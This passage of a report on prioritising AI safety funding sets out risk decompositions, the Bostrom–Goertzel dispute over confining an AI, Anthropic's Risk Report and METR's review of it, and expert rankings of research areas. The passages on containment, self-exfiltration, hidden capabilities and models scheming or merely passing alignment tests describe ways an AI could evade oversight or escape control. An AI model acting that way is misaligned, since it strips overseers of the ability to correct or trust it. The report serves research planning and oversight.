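The weighted averages multiply to their overall estimate of 25%.

The two values for containment are close because the dispute concerns only one factor, whether people would notice an AI's bad values in time. Containment also depends on the speed of takeoff and the strength of the restrictions.

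Goertzel's figure in the last row is as high as 0.5, even though he thinks nearly all superintelligent minds will converge on the same values. He admits that those values may be abstract enough to allow much that people today would find abhorrent.

The table can also help a funder decide which dispute to investigate first. With the other two conditions at their weighted averages, the risk is about 42% if Bostrom is right about giving an AI safe goals and about 18% if Goertzel is. The corresponding figures are 27% and 14% for the AI's own goals, and 30% and 25% for containment. On these numbers, research into how hard it is to teach an AI human values would be the most informative.

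The two men also disagree about confinement. Bostrom has suggested a single international project whose scientists would be physically isolated, with one carefully vetted channel to the outside world. Goertzel would prefer an open project because he thinks an AI that deals with many people and other AIs is less likely to develop in an unwanted direction. Baum and colleagues point out that the two men seem to be worried about different conditions. Bostrom wants containment to hold, while Goertzel wants the AI to learn good values, which is harder if it has little contact with others.

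The paper doesn't estimate the size of either effect, so the next table uses invented numbers. Moderate confinement lowers the probability that containment fails by 0.1, but raises the probability that the attempt to give the AI safe goals fails by 0.05. Strict confinement lowers the first probability by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.35, up to a maximum of 1.

| Confinement | Risk on Bostrom's values | Risk on Goertzel's values | Risk on the weighted averages |
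|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 10% | 25% |
| Moderate | 45% | 9% | 22% |
| Strict | 38% | 11% | 25% |

Strict confinement is best under Bostrom's assumptions, because teaching the AI good values would probably fail anyway, so isolating it would do little to reduce the chance of success. Under Goertzel's assumptions, strict confinement is worse than none. Someone unsure which of them is right should choose moderate confinement.

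Baum and colleagues suggest putting a large collection of human decisions and ethical reflection inside the confined system. If that reduced the cost of strict confinement from 0.35 to 0.05, strict confinement would be best in all three columns. So a funder might do better to pay for that collection than for more argument between the two camps.

Baum and colleagues add that both men may be wrong, and that other views could put the risk almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

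### Why Anthropic's risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also divides a risk into parts. It makes eight claims to support its conclusion that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Most of these claims correspond to parts of the threefold division.

| Claims | What they concern | Nearest part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models probably don't have strong hidden capabilities | Decisive advantage |
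| 2 to 4 | Misalignment, known or unknown, is very unlikely or would do little expected harm | Goals |
| 5 and 6 | Safeguards would probably mitigate catastrophic harm | Decisive advantage, through containment |
| 7 | The company has considered the right threats | Completeness of the division |
| 8 | The risk that somebody deliberately made a model misaligned is low | Goals |

Anthropic is less confident in some of these claims than in others. It considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would mitigate the harm if a model were misaligned in every situation without anyone knowing. For that risk, the argument depends heavily on the models not being misaligned, or not being very capable.

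Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluation group METR, examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess in October was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

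Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it or redact any part, but redacted nothing. METR had far more private data for its November review of the section on automated research.

For setting priorities, the reason for the low rating matters more than the rating itself. The second factor, the chance that a model gains a decisive advantage, is small because capabilities are limited, and they won't stay limited. Suppose that chance is 0.1%, and a model that gains such an advantage has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk, given a launch, is 0.03%. If the next generation raises the chance of a decisive advantage to 5%, the risk rises 50-fold to 1.5%, even though work on the models' goals has got no worse.

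A funder who took the low rating as a sign that alignment was going well might cut alignment's budget just before the money was most needed. Research on goals can take years, so a funder should use the factors that will apply when the research is finished. In the grant example at the start, if the chance of a decisive advantage is about to rise from 0.3 to 0.6, lowering the catastrophe factor by 0.1 becomes worth 4.8 points instead of 2.4.

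### What 53 experts would fund

Funders choose between projects rather than factors. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to rank 105 areas of technical research. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 of them rated areas in their own fields between December 2024 and March 2025.

The experts scored two statements about each area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The *importance* statement was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic impact). The *tractability* statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. An area's *promise* was the product of its two average scores.

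| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which capabilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, persuasion and awareness of the situation | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Controlling models that nobody trusts | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 |
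| Controlling access to models and securing their interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 11.00 |

The first four rows are the survey's top four. The fifth row ranked 15th, and the last two come from the survey's list of areas that are important but hard to advance with $10 million.

Most of the top areas involve predicting, testing or monitoring what AI can do. This work lowers any of the three factors only if somebody uses the results, for example to cancel a launch or tighten containment. A funder who followed the ranking without checking whether developers act on test results could fund a lot of excellent measurement without reducing risk.

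The ranking depends heavily on the size of the grant. In security, for example, access control scored higher for importance than nearly everything else, but the experts doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger, coordinated programmes for such work over two to five years. A government with $500 million to spend should therefore probably have different priorities from a small foundation.

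The ranking also has some serious weaknesses:

- Few people rated each area. Only three scored the importance of the top one, and all gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, it would have dropped to third. Detecting capabilities that are hidden or that nobody has measured came sixth with 16 ratings, so its high score is better supported.
- Agreement that research would "significantly" reduce the risk doesn't show by how much. An expert who expects an area to cut the risk by a tenth and one who expects another area to cut it by half might both answer "strongly agree".
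- The list deliberately excludes governance, so it can't show whether laws or agreements to prevent launches would be a better use of the money.
- The harm threshold is far below a global catastrophe, and research that prevents a $10 billion accident may do little about a takeover.
- Two of the 15 areas listed as most promising scored below 4 for tractability, though the survey describes 4 as the minimum.

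O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and recommend treating the results as one piece of evidence among many. They also report that one expert worried that research in the top-ranked area, predicting new capabilities, might help developers create them.

### When the probabilities are guesses

The calculations so far all depend on probabilities that nobody has measured. Cotra calls the science of losing control of AI nascent, "to put it generously", and says it has no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results from alignment tests, but it's hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests.

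Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, recommends separating randomness from ignorance, which a single probability mixes together. For example, you might have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank.

- *Belief* measures the evidence in favour. One side out of six definitely has a star, so Belief in rolling a star is 1/6.
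- *Plausibility* is what remains after subtracting the evidence against. Two sides definitely have no star, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6.
- A *probability* estimate based on the visible sides would be 1/3.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility is due to ignorance, and it would disappear if you saw the other three sides.

Policymakers can get the same information by asking an expert how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't, in addition to the usual question about probability. Whatever is left over is ignorance, so the three amounts add up to 1. The probability is the evidence in favour divided by the total evidence.

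This can reveal what a disagreement is about. In one study, a sceptical group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that the groups could nevertheless agree exactly on the strength of the evidence *for* a catastrophe:

| Group | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
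| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

If the groups really held these views, more arguments that AI is dangerous would not address their disagreement, and a funder should instead examine why the sceptics feel reassured. But nobody asked the groups the extra questions, and the reasons they gave suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe.

The method can be applied to the three-part formula too. These invented figures give the same probabilities as before:

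| Factor | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| Advantage, given launch | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.3 |
| Catastrophe, given both | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

The risk is still 12%. But if the evidence about each factor is independent, Belief in a catastrophe is 0.72 × 0.06 × 0.20, or less than 1%, while its Plausibility is 0.82 × 0.86 × 0.80, or about 56%. Ignorance is greatest for the second factor, so before paying for a containment method, a funder might pay to find out how easily an AI could gain a decisive advantage.

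The extra questions also affect how to combine experts' judgments. Suppose two experts with separate evidence are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If neither has any evidence against one, their combined Belief is 32%, because each expert's evidence supports the other's. If the remaining 85% and 80% are evidence against a catastrophe, the combined Belief is far lower and depends on how the analyst handles the conflict between the experts. *Yager's rule* counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. *Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and scales up the rest, which gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility.

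Neither rule suits experts who have all read the same papers, because both would count the same evidence more than once. For these experts, Lohn describes *logarithmic pooling*, which works roughly like averaging.

Lohn admits that the rules can produce paradoxical results and that none is always best. Experts have also had more practice estimating probabilities than Belief, and both are attempts to quantify something unknowable. The main benefit is in communication, since a committee that sees "12%" may not realise that, for two of the three numbers behind it, ignorance outweighs all the evidence.

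### Signs that a division is misdirecting effort

A funder who sorts every proposal into the same few parts may not notice what the parts leave out. One warning sign is that serious incidents keep happening outside them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says most coverage of the August report led with the rise in the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". Another section of the report disclosed that filters meant to stop the models from helping build biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for 11 months, until April 2026. A funder whose division covered only AI takeover would have had no category for this. Reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people worry less about other harms from AI, but a budget can still leave those harms unfunded.

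A budget that never changes is also a bad sign. A programme that gives each part a third of its money every year, whatever anyone discovers, is using the division to avoid disputes between its departments. The METR review, for example, should have made a funder reconsider the balance between goals and containment. If nobody can name a finding that would move money from one part to another, the division isn't guiding the spending.

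Applicants may start describing their work to fit the categories that get funded. Someone who wants to ease an AI race between two countries might call the work "containment research" and add an unnecessary technical chapter. The funder then gets worse proposals and misleading statistics about what it supports.

Sometimes every team reports progress while the overall risk stays the same. For example, the containment team might isolate an AI more strictly and so deprive the goals team of the human contact its method needs. Each team would meet its own target, so someone has to re-estimate the overall risk from time to time, using the same assumptions for every part.

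Finally, the top priority may depend on a single disputed number. A funder can check this by repeating the calculation with values from people who disagree, as in the confinement example. If the top priority changes, it may be better to investigate that number, or choose a project that does reasonably well either way, than to rely entirely on one expert's value.

A cheap precaution is to reserve perhaps a tenth of the budget for good proposals that fit none of the sub-problems, or fit several at once. If reviewers keep finding their best projects among these, the division needs redrawing.
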